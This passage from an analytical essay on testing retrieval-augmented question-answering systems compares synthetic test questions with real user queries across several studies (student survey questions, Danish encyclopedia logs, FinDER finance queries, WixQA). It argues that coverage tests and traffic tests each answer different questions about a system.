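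A program that returns the five most requested pages for every question gets a Hit@5 of 0.545 on the student questions, the same as the best retriever. It scores this high because students ask about the same few things. Among the student questions that have a correct source, the academic calendar alone is the source for a quarter, the three most requested pages cover 44%, and the next two cover another 10%. On the synthetic questions, the program scores only 0.233.

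The comparison slightly favors the program, because the researchers picked its five pages after seeing the questions. The program would also fail on every question about any other page, while the retrievers presumably succeed on some of those. But the result shows that a Hit@5 of 0.545 is, by itself, weak evidence of a retriever's quality when so many questions concern the same few pages. Tests of retrievers on real traffic should report this baseline next to the retriever's score.

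The study covers one faculty and one way of generating questions. Students were answering a survey, so they may have written more briefly than they would to a chatbot. Several questions came from the same person, so the 322 questions are not fully independent. Two annotators, who had also assembled the documents, matched the questions to their sources, with one annotator per question. They reviewed ambiguous cases together, but there is no figure for how often they would have agreed on the rest.

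### When keyword search does help short queries

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) avoids the problem of relying on a survey by using search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia. It compares 1,000 real queries from the logs with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote those questions as short keyword phrases for the second set and as natural questions for the third.

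The real queries averaged seven words, about as many as in Warsaw, but keyword search helped here. Similarity search alone returned sources for 62.6% of the real queries, and the hybrid did so for 72.2%. Keyword search probably helped because encyclopedia users often type the name of a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), and the article on that topic contains those words. A student's query like "Timetable?" may match dozens of faculty pages. The best retriever for short queries therefore depends on the documents, so a company can't assume that the conclusion from Warsaw applies to its own.

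The synthetic sets were also misleading about the benefit of HyDE, a method in which a language model first writes a hypothetical answer and the system then searches for text that resembles it. On the real queries, HyDE returned sources for 86.4%, 14 points more than the hybrid, but it took 96 seconds per answer instead of 37. On the synthetic keyword phrases, its lead was 33 points. Making machine-written questions short was therefore not enough to make them produce the same results as real ones.

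When the hybrid search had already found sources for a real query, adding HyDE mostly made no difference. According to a judge model, it made the answer worse in 21% of these cases and better in 19%. The encyclopedia could run the hybrid search first, which needs less computation, and use HyDE only for queries that return nothing.

The headline figures exaggerate the contrast between synthetic and real queries. Hussain and Nielbo write that over 90% of the synthetic queries seemed to need a language model's help with the search, compared with 27.8% of the real ones. The 27.8% is the share for which the hybrid returned no sources. By the same measure, the figure for the synthetic keyword phrases would be about 40%, which is still a large difference. This estimate follows from HyDE returning sources for 93% to 95% of synthetic queries and leading the hybrid by 33 points.

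### How finance professionals phrase a question

*FinDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,703 questions collected from a service that hedge fund analysts, portfolio managers and investment bankers use. The answers come from the annual reports of 490 large American companies. To answer the query "Recent CAGR in MS trading revenue", a system has to work out that MS is Morgan Stanley and CAGR is the compound annual growth rate. About 90% of the questions contain at least three abbreviations or specialist terms, by a language model's count.

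OmniEval's rule that questions must be self-contained would discourage this kind of query, but professionals don't follow such a rule when they search.

Experts then rewrote 500 randomly chosen queries as clear, complete questions. The information needed stayed the same, so any difference in the results should come from the wording. The scores below are retrieval precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

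| Retriever | Original queries | Rewritten questions | Gain from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 2.3 |
| GTE | 18.1 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| mE5 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 3.5 |
| E5-Mistral | 25.7 | 33.9 | 8.2 |

All four retrievers did better on the clearer, rewritten questions than on the originals. The best one ranked first on both sets, leading the runner-up by 12.9 points on the rewritten questions and 7.6 on the originals. GTE and mE5 swapped places, but the gaps between them were too small to mean much. A company that tested only with well-formed questions would still pick the right retriever here, but would overestimate its performance.

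FinDER's questions use real users' wording, but the mix of questions doesn't reflect what users actually ask. Choi and colleagues removed duplicates, balanced the questions across companies and dropped any question whose answer wasn't in the annual report. These steps removed nearly a fifth of the original 7,000 questions. Three of the eight topic categories have exactly 490 questions each, the same as the number of companies, so the mix of topics looks planned too. The set can't show which questions analysts ask most, or how often the documents don't contain an answer.

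### Words a searcher would not know yet

A machine-written query can also contain knowledge that the searcher lacks. In one task, a friend has returned from Britain during an outbreak of mad cow disease, and the searcher wants to know the symptoms. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model's query included "prion" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms that the searcher would probably learn only from the results.

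In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) looked for such terms in 77,004 queries that eight models wrote for 100 search tasks. They flagged a term if it was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the task description and from every human query for that task. They flagged 7.4% of the terms, not counting generic words. Human checkers confirmed about two-thirds of the flagged terms they inspected, so the true share may be nearer 5%. Two of the five prompts showed the models text or terms from relevant documents, which presumably raised the overall share.

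In this test, the flagged terms explained less than 2% of the variation in overall evaluation results, so they were a minor problem for rankings. OmniEval may have more of them because GPT-4 always had the source passage in front of it. Telling the models to avoid such terms only reduced the problem. Selecting queries afterwards removed 99% of the flagged terms, but that method needs human queries for comparison, which a company usually lacks before launch.

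### Coverage and traffic

Defenders of synthetic tests can reply that these comparisons are the wrong way to evaluate them. A coverage test checks whether a system can handle questions from all parts of the collection, while a traffic test estimates how well the system will serve its users. Kucia and Gawlik make this argument and recommend using both kinds of test.

Coverage is worth testing. The Warsaw students' questions needed only 53 sources, so a test made from them would leave most of the faculty's pages untested. Some rare questions are also important. Few bank customers ask what to do about a suspicious transfer, but a wrong answer could cost one of them a lot of money.

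*WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of test for the website builder Wix. GPT-4o wrote one question for each of the 6,221 articles in the company's help centre, and experts wrote answers to 200 real customer questions. About a third of the articles are about features that Wix doesn't offer, so about a third of the synthetic questions are too, regardless of how often customers ask about them. Of the real questions, 27% needed more than one article. None of the synthetic questions did, because each came from a single article, so a test can include every document and still miss a whole class of questions.

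The defence works for some decisions and not for others:

| Decision | Whether a synthetic coverage test is enough |
|---|---|
| Find documents that the retriever can't reach | Yes, if the test has questions about each document |
| Check that an update hasn't damaged retrieval | Mostly, though it may miss damage that affects only short or vague queries |
| Reject a setup that does much worse than the others | Usually, as with the MiniLM embeddings |
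| Pay for a slower or more expensive system | No, because the size of the improvement can be very different on real questions |
| Choose between answering models with similar scores | No, given the inconsistent rankings that van Elburg and colleagues found |
| Predict how many users will get a correct answer | No |
| Set rules for when the system should decline | No, unless the test includes questions the documents can't answer |

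This defence applies only partly to OmniEval. Its synthetic test has about 7,900 items, each with one marked passage, so it covers at most about 2% of the 362,558 passages in the corpus and can't show which documents are hard to reach. Its grid is still useful for finding broad weaknesses. But Wang and colleagues also use it to rank systems, and claiming to test coverage doesn't justify a ranking that people will read as a guide to which system works best.

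Even 50 to 100 real questions, the number Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting before launch, can add a lot. If half of 100 questions had no source in the collection, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 40% to 60%, which is precise enough to show that the system needs a way to decline to answer. But 100 questions would rarely be enough to choose between two retrievers whose scores differ by a few points. A company could start with these questions, add more from its logs after launch, and repeat the comparison once it has several hundred.
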